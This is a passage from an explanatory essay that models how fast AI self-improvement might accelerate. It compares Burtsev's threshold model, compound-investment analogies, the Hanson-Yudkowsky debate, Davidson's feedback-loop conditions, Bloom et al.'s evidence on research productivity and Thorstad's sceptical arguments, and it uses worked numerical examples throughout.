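If doubling a laboratory's budget makes its capability rise twice as fast, the laboratory also meets harder problems and gains better tools twice as fast. Both effects on a lead double, so the larger budget doesn't change which effect is stronger.

If x rises by 0.1 a year, σ is 2, R_AI is 1.2 and the feedback is immediate, a small lead grows by 4% a year. Doubling the speed of research raises that to 8%. If R_AI is 0.75 instead, the lead shrinks by 5% a year, or by 10% at double the speed.

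Fast progress is therefore weak evidence about whether AI research is above or below the threshold, and a lead that grows by 4% a year would be very hard to distinguish from luck. Burtsev concludes that a research system could become self-amplifying before anyone noticed the acceleration. To detect the change, researchers would need to estimate the gain and the hardening over several development cycles, because the slope of a benchmark score combines both with everything else that affects the score.

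The threshold is independent of spending only in the simplest version of the model. Burtsev notes that extra computing power could also raise a or χ, or shorten the delay. A laboratory that spends money on faster testing might therefore change R_AI.

### A speed limit set by the delay

Spending can't make the amplification arbitrarily fast either. Let v be the speed at which x is rising, and suppose a small lead is growing at a rate λ. The feedback arriving today comes from the lead as it was a time τ ago, when it was smaller by a factor of e^(−λτ). Setting growth equal to feedback minus hardening gives

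λ = vσ·R_AI·e^(−λτ) − vσ

Divide by vσ and rearrange, and the equation becomes

R_AI·e^(−λτ) = 1 + λ/(vσ)

For a growing lead, the right-hand side is always more than 1. So e^(λτ) must be less than R_AI, which means that

λ < ln(R_AI)/τ

As v increases, λ approaches this limit but never reaches it. Each trip round the loop takes τ and multiplies a lead by at most R_AI.

With an R_AI of 1.5 and a delay of six months, a lead can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every half-year, or 2.25 a year, however much money the laboratory spends. The lead takes at least ten months to double, or five if the delay is cut to three months. The formula is the same as for the doubling time of a chain reaction, with R_AI in place of k and the delay in place of the generation time. Ord also gives the generation time a central role in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In practice, another limit might apply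 first, because researchers and AI agents can only do so much work in parallel before coordination slows them down.

### Why the amplification ends

Burtsev assumes that any given approach to AI has a ceiling, X, and that the productivity of direct research falls to zero as capability approaches it:

f(x) = (1 − x/X)^β

The exponent β controls how quickly research gets harder on the way up. This formula gives a hardening of

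σ = β/(X − x)

With X = 1 and β = 2, the hardening is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the ceiling, 10 at four-fifths and 20 at nine-tenths. As long as the gain stays finite, R_AI must fall below 1 before the ceiling. Progress then continues, but the self-amplifying phase is over.

This ending follows from the assumed shape of f(x). If the hardening stayed constant, R_AI could remain above 1 indefinitely. Burtsev presents the result as applying within one research paradigm, and a breakthrough could raise the ceiling and restart the amplification. For example, if a is 3 and capability has reached 0.8, R_AI is about 0.3, and raising the ceiling from 1 to 1.5 would lift R_AI to 1.05. AI progress might then come in bursts, each following a new idea and eventually running out.

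People often dismiss runaway growth on the grounds that it must hit a ceiling, since no physical process can continue to infinity. The reply on the If Anyone Builds It website is that a bullet also has a maximum speed and still pierces skin. Burtsev's scenarios support this reply, because they all have the same ceiling but differ enormously in how quickly capability approaches it.

### From 72 years to less than six months

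To see how much the feedback could matter, Burtsev runs the model for a single research system with five values of a. He starts from x = 0 in 2026 and sets the ceiling at 1. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much greater performance on the same tasks, at 0.8. The delay is six months. Closure starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 as capability grows.

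Burtsev's paper is a preprint. He says there are no direct empirical estimates of the gain, the hardening exponent or the speed at which closure rises, and that he chose values to produce different kinds of behaviour. The table gives worked examples, not a forecast. Its R_AI values follow from his formulas, and the times are his results.

| Scenario | Gain, a | R_AI at start | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | AGI to ASI, years |
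|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weakly self-amplifying | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The 72-year interval without feedback depends on the model's assumptions. Burtsev chose the baseline pace so that AGI arrives in 2050 without feedback, in line with the median date in a recent survey of experts. With a β of 2, reaching ASI at 0.8 takes four times as long as reaching AGI at 0.5. Had he placed ASI at 0.7, the interval would have been 32 years, and at 0.9 it would have been 192. The scenarios may also count some of AI's help with research twice, because the experts who gave the 2050 date may already have allowed for it.

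In the two fastest scenarios, R_AI is above 1 from the first day, so AI research is already self-amplifying in 2026. When a is 6, R_AI falls below 1 at a capability of about 0.67, between AGI and ASI. When a is 15, R_AI stays above 1 until capability reaches about 0.87, and the whole transition happens within a single burst.

Across the table, feedback moves the date of ASI much more than the date of AGI, because its effects compound along the way. With the strongest feedback, AGI comes 19.5 years sooner than with none, and ASI comes 91 years sooner. We should therefore be wary of inferring how long takeoff will last from when it starts. Two researchers could disagree by only a few years about when AGI will arrive, but by decades about how long it would take to get from AGI to ASI.

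The slower scenarios also show that feedback can speed up progress substantially while R_AI is below the threshold of 1. With a gain of 0.5, R_AI never gets above 0.18, and ASI still arrives about 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. With a gain of 3, R_AI is above 1 only while capability rises from roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and it falls to about 0.75 by the time of AGI. The entire AGI-to-ASI interval is below the threshold, yet it takes 11.8 years instead of 72 because the accumulated improvements still raise research productivity. They make research about three and a half times as productive at AGI as it would be at the same capability without feedback, and nearly nine times as productive at ASI.

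## What changes if self-improvement works like reinvested capital?

An improvement to an AI system stays in use after it has led to another, just as money in a savings account is still there after it has earned interest. A neutron in a chain reaction is absorbed when it splits a nucleus, so compound investment may describe self-improvement better. Unlike a chain reaction, compound investment can grow without crossing a threshold, and its speed depends on how much of the return people reinvest.

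### Compound growth

Let W be an investor's wealth and i the return on it in one period, such as 5% a year. The investor reinvests a share, s, of that return and spends the rest. The return is i·W and the reinvested part is s·i·W, so wealth at the end of the period is

W + s·i·W = W(1 + s·i)

The next period starts from this larger sum, and after n periods

W(n) = W(0)·(1 + s·i)^n

With a return of 5% a year, the time that wealth takes to double depends heavily on the share reinvested:

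| Share of the return reinvested | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 10% | 0.5% | 139 years |
| 50% | 2.5% | 28 years |
| 80% | 4% | 18 years |
| 100% | 5% | 14 years |

This is the formula for a chain reaction with 1 + s·i in place of the multiplication factor, k. In a pile, k can be anything from zero upwards, because the reaction has to replace the neutrons it uses up. An investor keeps the principal, which accounts for the 1, and adds the reinvested return to it. Wealth therefore grows whenever the return is positive and the investor reinvests some of it. If the return rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the growth rate doubles, but the increase doesn't cross a threshold between decline and growth.

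A threshold reappears if the principal wears out. Suppose a laboratory's chips earn 50% of their value each year and lose 20% of it to wear and obsolescence. The laboratory must reinvest 40% of what the chips earn to keep its stock constant, and if it reinvests everything, the stock grows by 30% a year. Algorithms don't wear out like this, so growth without a threshold describes software better than it describes hardware.

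The formula also assumes that i stays the same however large W becomes. If i changes in proportion to W^(p−1), wealth follows the growth equation, dW/dt = c·W^p, with s as part of the constant c. Reinvesting more then speeds up growth without changing its type. Growth stays exponential only if returns stay constant as W grows. In the Jones model of research, by contrast, each improvement is harder to find than the last.

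### The friend with one bond

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines explaining compound interest to a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend buys a ten-year bond for $10,000 that pays $500 a year, and plans to spend the $500. He believes he has set up a feedback loop because he has used his earnings to increase his earning power. But his total earnings after t years have only risen from 100,000·t dollars to 100,500·t, which is still linear growth.

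The friend then offers to buy a $100 bond every year. Yudkowsky tests this by imagining that the friend unexpectedly receives $10,000. If the friend buys $100 of bonds regardless, the windfall makes no lasting difference to his earnings. If he habitually invests half of any money he finds, the windfall raises his earning power, and he puts part of the extra income into more bonds. Investing 0.1% of all his earnings would also create a loop, but a very weak one.

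Finally, the friend puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the coupons, which gives him 100,000·1.04^t dollars after t years. After 30 years, he has about $324,000 in bonds. If he had spent every coupon, he would still have $100,000.

Yudkowsky compares the single bond to a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) that optimises its own code. The compiler speeds itself up once and then cannot improve itself further.

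He also applied the windfall test to Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip roughly every 18 months. He guessed that the doubling time would change by about a month if Intel's engineers had been forced to use computers from 1998 or had received sealed ones from 2018. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate modern chips on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old machines together, though he admitted that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. The feedback would be much stronger if the engineers were software running on the chips they designed, because chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

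For an AI laboratory, the equivalent of a windfall of capital would be getting next year's model today, without any explanation of how it works. If research then sped up a great deal, the feedback from better models to faster research would be strong. A laboratory that used its models only to serve customers, and paid the profits to its shareholders, would be spending its returns instead of reinvesting them.

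Hanson objected in the comments that a loop of factors that encourage one another need not produce accelerating growth. The friend's final plan is an example of such a loop, since its growth rate stays at 4% a year. Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky's model of the engineers left out items that even the simplest standard growth models include.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

By 2013, Yudkowsky was using the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for what an AI system gains by using its thinking to build better minds. These returns correspond to i, the interest rate in the compound-interest formula. Yudkowsky left their size as an open problem, and the formula can't forecast anything without it.

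A bond pays dollars on dollars, so its return is a percentage. An AI system puts in thinking and gets back a better design, but there is no agreed scale of intelligence for measuring whether that design is 5% or 50% better. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", that raising a system's intelligence by some amount raises the intelligence of the systems it can design by the same amount. If this is true, the gains don't shrink from one generation to the next, but nobody can check it without such a scale.

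A single i also covers several kinds of investment whose returns may be very different. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that more minds, faster minds, larger minds and better-designed minds scale differently. Ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, but it can't do in four years what a human does in one.

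Having several ways to improve could help an AI system keep its returns up, because it could switch when one stops yielding gains, as an investor moves money out of an investment that stops paying. This is why Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement resembles economics more than physics. He proposed that each side in the debate write down the curve of returns it believes in, so that historical evidence could rule some out.

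### Hanson's economy of specialists

Hanson agreed that improvements compound, but thought they did so across the whole economy. He opened the 2008 debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company chooses a set of tools that help to improve one another, then repeatedly uses the improved tools to improve the set further. It keeps its main advances to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

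Tools that improve other tools are common, and Hanson says bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. He counts at most three in human history that were large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because an effective tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

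Hanson had made the broader argument in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999). He credits the modern world's wealth to specialists working near one another, which makes them far better at improving their specialty. He suggests that futurists tend to overlook this because they picture a future community as something like a small, self-sufficient tribe. If a firm makes 1% of the improvements its tools depend on and then cuts itself off, it has to become a hundred times as productive to replace what it has lost. In Hanson's model, W is therefore the capital of the whole economy. He also expected the gains to spread widely.

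Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's investment had a low return. His inventions did little to speed up further invention, so they couldn't lead to many more. Yudkowsky thinks the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. A high enough return could make up for a small start. For example, a firm with 1% as much capital as the economy would catch up in about 12 years if it grew by 50% a year while the economy grew by 3%. Hanson doubted that growth would be so fast, because he didn't see why AI systems would gain more from past successes than human teams with good tools do. Engelbart's team gives that doubt some support, although people still did all of its thinking.

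Economy-wide compounding need not be slow, and Hanson expected the economy's doubling time to fall to months. He has long studied a future in which computers run emulations of human brains. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he explained that the number of emulated workers could grow as fast as factories could make them, so the economy could grow much faster than it can with a human population.

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* uses the same point about labour to explain why reinvestment hasn't already led to explosive growth. Businesses can add machines and buildings as the economy grows, but they can't add workers in the same way. Suppose the elasticity of output with respect to machines is one-third. Doubling the machines without adding workers then raises output by only 26%, so each machine produces 37% less than before and the return on further investment falls. If machines could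 do all the work, doubling them would double output and the return wouldn't fall.

Trammell and Korinek review economic models of full automation and find that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own. This result favours Hanson's emphasis on the wider economy, though we can infer little from it about how any one firm would fare.

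### From better models to more chips

AI companies already have a financial feedback loop. A better model attracts customers and investors, their money buys chips, and the chips help to produce the next model. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two uses for these chips. Some train the next model, which makes it more capable even if nobody finds a better algorithm. Others run experiments and AI systems that do research, which helps to find better algorithms. Revenue can also pay for data, and economic growth generates more of it.

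The same loop can describe one company's revenue or a whole country's output. Reinvestment is easier for a single company, because it can buy more chips without raising their price much.

AI sales pay for only part of these chips. Large technology companies can also use revenue from advertising, shopping and other software, and developers such as OpenAI have raised tens of billions of dollars from investors.

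A company that invests more than it earns has an s above 1 in the compound-interest formula. Whether its investors are part of the feedback loop depends on why they invest, and Yudkowsky's windfall test applies here too. If each better model persuades them to invest more, they strengthen the loop, and they act sooner than customers because they invest before the revenue arrives. If they would have invested anyway, they are more like the outside source that feeds a pile below its threshold. Rapid growth in chip spending looks much the same in both cases until the investors lose interest.

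### Loops that are too weak alone

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models technological and economic feedback loops. Research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, which is the technological feedback, and higher output pays for more research, which is the economic feedback. Ideas also become harder to find. In the model, growth is explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the loops together are strong enough to overcome these diminishing returns.

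Suppose there are only two stocks, software and chips, and a 1% rise in either one speeds up additions to that stock by 0.7%. On its own, each stock grows more slowly than exponentially. But suppose each stock also helps the other grow. A 1% rise in chips speeds up additions to software by 0.4%, and a 1% rise in software speeds up additions to chips by 0.4%, because better models bring in more money to buy chips. If both stocks rise by 1%, additions to each rise by 0.7% + 0.4%, or 1.1%. Additions now rise by a larger percentage than the stocks, so their growth rates increase.

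With many unequal stocks, the calculation starts from a table of all these percentages. The table's dominant eigenvalue takes the place of 1.1, and growth is explosive when this eigenvalue exceeds 1.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this condition to AI companies and reduce it to a sum of three routes. In the earlier example of software feedback, a 1% rise in efficiency made AI 0.8% more capable, each 1% of capability sped up research by 1%, and past discoveries contributed a further 0.1 directly. The growth exponent, p, was 0.9, just short of acceleration. To bring in money, suppose also that:

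- 1% more capability raises revenue by 0.25%, and purchases of chips rise in proportion to revenue;
- 1% more computing power for training makes AI 0.8% more capable, the same as for efficiency;
- 1% more computing power for research speeds up research by 0.5%.

The three routes then have these strengths:

| Route | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Better software makes AI better at improving software | 0.8 ÷ 0.9 | 0.89 |
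| Revenue buys chips for training | 0.25 × 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Revenue buys chips for research | 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Total | | 1.20 |

Dividing by 0.9 (1 minus the direct contribution of 0.1) accounts for how past discoveries help with the next one. The total reaches 1, although no single route does. If better AI brought in no extra revenue, the total would fall to 0.89.

The numbers are invented, and the assumption about chip purchases is generous. If every company tried to expand at once, chip prices would rise and 1% more revenue would buy less than 1% more chips.

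Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% automation in other sectors, growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. It suggests that even a modest contribution from the rest of the economy can matter a lot when the software loop is already strong. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which no laboratory has achieved.

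### Why money is slower than software

Better software can go straight back into research, but money takes longer to reinvest. Customers have to adopt the new model and pay for it, or investors have to agree to a new round of funding, before anyone can order more chips and build a data centre for them.

Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calculation partly because they expect them to be slower. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Todd suggests that the algorithmic loop may take a few months and the other loops five to 20 years.

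The delay matters here in the same way as the generation time in a chain reaction. If a stock grows by 50% on each trip round the loop, it doubles in less than four months when a trip takes two months, and in about three and a half years when a trip takes two years.

Investors can shorten the wait for customers' money, but they can't get a chip factory built sooner. The condition for explosive growth doesn't include these delays, so a company could meet it with the help of the money loop and still wait years for much acceleration. A strong software loop could move faster, unless it ran short of computing power and had to wait for the next data centre.

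## What happens when each improvement is harder to find than the last?

Compound growth requires a rate of return that stays constant as the investment grows, which research may not offer. If researchers find the easy improvements to AI systems first, each later one takes more work, and the growth exponent p may fall below 1. Many sceptics expect self-improvement to slow down for this reason. Whether they are right depends on whether research gets harder faster than AI adds to the research workforce.

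### Growth that slows but never stops

The growth equation, dA/dt = c·A^p, is easiest to solve by following A^(1−p) instead of A. When p is below 1, this quantity rises at the constant speed (1−p)·c, because the powers of A cancel. If A starts at 1, then

A(t) = [1 + (1−p)·c·t]^(1/(1−p))

With p at 1/2, the outer exponent is 2 and A grows with the square of time. If c is 1 and t is in years, the formula becomes A = (1 + t/2)²:

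| Year | Efficiency, A | Speed, dA/dt | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 18 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 198 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Each year adds more efficiency than the year before, but the gain is a shrinking percentage of what the laboratory already has. For any p below 1, the growth rate eventually approaches 1/((1−p)·t), which doesn't depend on c. If p is 1/2, the growth rate after a century is about 2% a year. Doubling c would make A nearly four times as large by then but would barely change the growth rate.

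Progress that slows in this way has no ceiling, whatever the value of p. Even when p is −1, and progress slows in absolute terms, A grows as the square root of time and eventually passes any level. By contrast, a series of machines has a ceiling if each gain is half the previous one, as *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) also points out.

Anyone who expects self-improvement to level off completely therefore needs a stronger assumption than a p below 1, such as the fixed ceiling in Burtsev's model. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen suggested one possible cause, the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the mind, they need more and more specialised knowledge, and their theories become more complicated. If the difficulty rises steeply enough, progress could almost stop.

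### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of some output, such as crop yields, divided by the number of researchers working on it. If ideas stayed equally easy to find, a constant number of researchers would produce constant percentage growth, and this ratio would not change.

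One way to estimate the number of researchers is to divide spending on research and development by the average earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number the money could have hired. This method also gives less weight to less talented recruits, as long as companies pay them less.

One of the main cases in a 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law, with transistor counts doubling about every two years, or growing by 35% a year. They add up the research of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, and find that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed roughly constant. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year.

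The estimated fall in research productivity depends on which research is counted. Productivity falls by a factor of 8 if each firm's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and by a factor of 26 with a broad count. Counting only Intel's research gives a factor of 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so this figure probably reflects the company's growth more than the difficulty of the problem.

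Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for seed yields. In the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues find that it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. The economy-wide figure matters because productivity could fall in every industry without falling overall if inventors kept coming up with new kinds of product.

Research productivity did not fall in every case. It rose slightly on one of two measures for cotton, and in two categories of cancer research it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling. Ideas in a young field may get easier to find for a while.

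*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that other researchers dispute the general claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Some think that ideas are getting cheaper to produce or that the measurements are flawed. Others think that discoveries have become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That narrower claim is what matters for a growth model, and the semiconductor figures support it well.

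### The case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses this evidence to question whether self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because intelligence would have to keep growing very fast for a long time. Even if it doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to slow the growth.

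Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The first fish live in shallow water and bite readily, but the remaining ones are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. In one of his examples, drug companies had more than 40 drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He also cites Moore's law.

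He accepts that AI researchers could cope better than people with a large stock of existing knowledge, which would remove one cause of declining productivity. But he calls running out of easy discoveries "a feature of problems, not agents", so replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't make the remaining discoveries easier to find. Even a small decline in productivity would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

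Thorstad also uses this to answer Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which says that more intelligent systems can design proportionally more intelligent successors. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing comparable. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns won't diminish over a long series of improvements.

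Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil-reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Chess and Go are weak evidence because playing strength is measured in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, as Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. When a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially, so the same results can count as linear or exponential progress. The other tasks don't have this problem, and nobody has shown which scale matters for designing better AI.

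*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar case with a story about a manufacturing company. The company keeps investing its profits in research, which makes its factories more efficient and raises its profits further, until it makes everything on Earth and starts colonising other planets. No real company has done this, because a dollar of research can bring in less than a dollar of extra profit. For example, a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets might spend $5 million on a process that is 3% more efficient. That would save $300,000 a year, so the company would need more than 16 years to recover the cost.

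These figures don't quite show that the loop fades. A saving of $300,000 a year on $5 million is a return of 6%, and if the company could keep finding investments that good, its wealth would grow exponentially. Growth slows only if later improvements cost more or save less. The post's main argument is that they will. It predicts that each advance in AI will take more effort as AI systems become more capable, so the feedback might "converge rather than diverge". It suggests that progress could run at twice its usual pace for several years, or that AI researchers might only keep the existing pace going a little longer. Superhuman AI systems might start a rapid acceleration, but the difficulty of further progress could outweigh even their contribution.

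### When the workforce grows as well

Thorstad also discusses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which AI's rate of improvement is the design effort going into it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Diminishing returns increase recalcitrance, but they don't determine the design effort. Thorstad says in a footnote that his claim is about what fixed research inputs can produce. In a feedback loop, the inputs aren't fixed, because better AI means more researchers.

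The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, published a model in 1995 that accounts for both effort and difficulty:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here, L is the amount of research labour and δ (delta) is a constant that sets its productivity. When the exponent λ (lambda) is below 1, researchers duplicate discoveries or get in one another's way, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and multiplying it by ten makes progress about four times as fast.

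The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ·L^λ/A^β

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by about 29% every time A doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI laboratories have already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

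With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, so growth is always slower than exponential if ideas get harder to find, as the sceptics expect. Jones explained that exponential growth had continued anyway because a growing population supplied more and more researchers. In the long run, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of research labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this rule to calculate that, for technological progress to become ten times as fast, the number of researchers would have to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, and progress would take some time to catch up.

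Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If a laboratory has an amount of computing power C, and A is how efficiently its AI researchers use it, then L = C·A. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the growth equation again, with c = δ·C^λ and

p = 1 + λ − β

Every gain in efficiency makes the next one harder to find, which lowers p by β, but it also adds to the workforce, which raises p by λ. Growth is faster than exponential when the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1, and slower when they are below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reaches the same condition, and uses Davidson's term "software-only singularity" for growth above this threshold on a fixed stock of chips.

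Thorstad is right that putting AI systems to work on a problem doesn't make the problem easier. But research can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if the number of researchers grows quickly enough.

### Two cases on either side of the threshold

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes a year. The table compares two values of β, first with a fixed human workforce and then with AI researchers whose number grows with A:

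| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| p with a fixed human workforce | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| p with AI researchers | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Labour needed to keep the growth rate steady when A doubles | 1.8 times as much | 2.5 times as much |
| Labour that AI provides when A doubles | 2 times as much | 2 times as much |
| Time for A to rise about 1,000-fold, fixed human workforce | 75 years | 344 years |
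| Time for A to rise about 1,000-fold, AI researchers | 7.5 years | 20 years |

When β is 0.5, a laboratory needs 1.8 times as much labour to keep its growth rate steady after A doubles, and AI gives it twice as much, so the next doubling is about 7% faster. When β is 0.8, the laboratory needs 2.5 times as much labour but gets only twice as much, so the next doubling takes about 15% longer.

Thorstad's point that small declines add up over many cycles applies to both sides of this comparison. By the time A has risen 1,000-fold, difficulty has cut the growth rate by a factor of about 32 when β is 0.5, but the larger workforce has multiplied it by about 63, so each doubling takes six months instead of a year. When β is 0.8, difficulty has cut the growth rate by a factor of about 250, which the same increase in the workforce can't offset, so each doubling takes four years.

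Even in the slower case, AI researchers cut the time for a 1,000-fold rise from 344 years to 20, although the growth rate falls throughout.

### Moore's law looks different as a feedback loop

The 18-fold fall in semiconductor productivity depends on how much research people did as well as on how quickly the problem got harder, so it is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 0.2 for semiconductors, the smallest positive value among their cases, compared with 3.4 for the whole US economy. Productivity fell quickly because companies kept increasing their research, which used up the easy ideas sooner.

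The returns to research, r, are the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of research effort. From 1971 to 2014, research effort on chips doubled about four times while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, so r is about 5, far above the threshold. For the US economy, r is about 0.3. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1, but a lower λ would reduce their estimate of β by the same proportion and leave r unchanged.

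Better chips require factories and machines as well as research, and AI researchers can't supply those just by thinking faster, so an r of 5 doesn't mean that chip design is about to enter runaway growth. AI software may also have different returns from chips. Tadepalli's central estimate of r for AI software efficiency is 1.07, with a range that extends well above and below 1. But Moore's law shows that even when a field's research productivity is falling steeply, its returns can be high enough for progress to accelerate if its output could do the research.

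This also affects one of the warning signs in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. The post sensibly suggests comparing the pace of AI progress with growth in research spending, but says that progress sustained only by exponential growth in spending would be evidence against a takeoff. In the Jones model, however, steady exponential progress by human researchers needs exponentially growing effort whenever β is above 0, even if r is 5. Asking whether efficiency is growing faster than the effort going into it would be more informative.

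### What the derivation assumes

The formula p = 1 + λ − β holds computing power fixed, which is a reasonable approximation if efficiency grows much faster than the stock of chips. If the stock also grows, growth in the slower case does not have to keep slowing indefinitely. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.8, A eventually grows three times as fast as computing power, so if computing power grew by 10% a year, efficiency would grow by about 30%. The derivation also counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, although they need additional computing power for experiments.

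A larger assumption is that AI labour can fully replace human labour. The Jones model measures all research labour on a single scale, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same objection applies to AI systems, since a million copies of a mediocre system might never have the idea that a better one would have.

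Tadepalli replaces the single scale with a set of research tasks, some of which only people can do at first. Efficiency increases the amount of work AI does on the tasks it can already perform, and capability increases the share of tasks it can perform. Each has its own returns, and growth accelerates indefinitely only if both are above 1. The efficiency returns are the familiar r if a 1% rise in A gives 1% more AI labour. The capability returns are

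λ·μ/((1 − σ)·β)

where μ (mu) is the percentage fall in the share of human-only tasks when A rises by 1%, and σ (sigma) measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. It is 0 when they can't substitute for each other at all.

In the faster case from before, λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and efficiency returns are 1.2. If μ is 0.3 and σ is 0.6, capability returns are only 0.9, and growth eventually becomes slightly slower than exponential, with a p of 0.95, because people can't keep up with their share of the work. In this model, growth can accelerate without full automation, but only if the human share shrinks quickly enough.

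Even if AI could do every task, doubling the number of copies might not double the useful labour. One commenter on *rebooting the singularity*, a post about Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's reply to recent sceptics, argued that identical copies would share the same blind spots, whereas each new human researcher brings different training and ideas. The post's author replied by imagining a machine that could copy Ava, a talented researcher. The copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, while a company that kept hiring people would have to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter accepted that a few copies of Ava would add output roughly in proportion, but not that a whole company of them would.

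The point they disagree on could decide the outcome when r is close to 1. Suppose a 1% rise in A adds only 0.8% to effective research labour. The workforce then adds 0.48 (0.6 × 0.8) to p instead of 0.6. In the faster case, this lowers p from 1.1 to 0.98, so growth is no longer faster than exponential.

The derivation also treats λ and β as constants, although β could rise as current methods are exhausted, like the hardening in Burtsev's model. Thorstad's objection to Chalmers applies here too: a favourable measurement at one point can't show that returns will stay above 1 while AI improves a thousandfold. An r below 1 today wouldn't rule out later acceleration, because AI might open up a new field where ideas are easier to find, as they were for a time in cancer research.

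## Can a shortage of computing power, data or people stop the loop?

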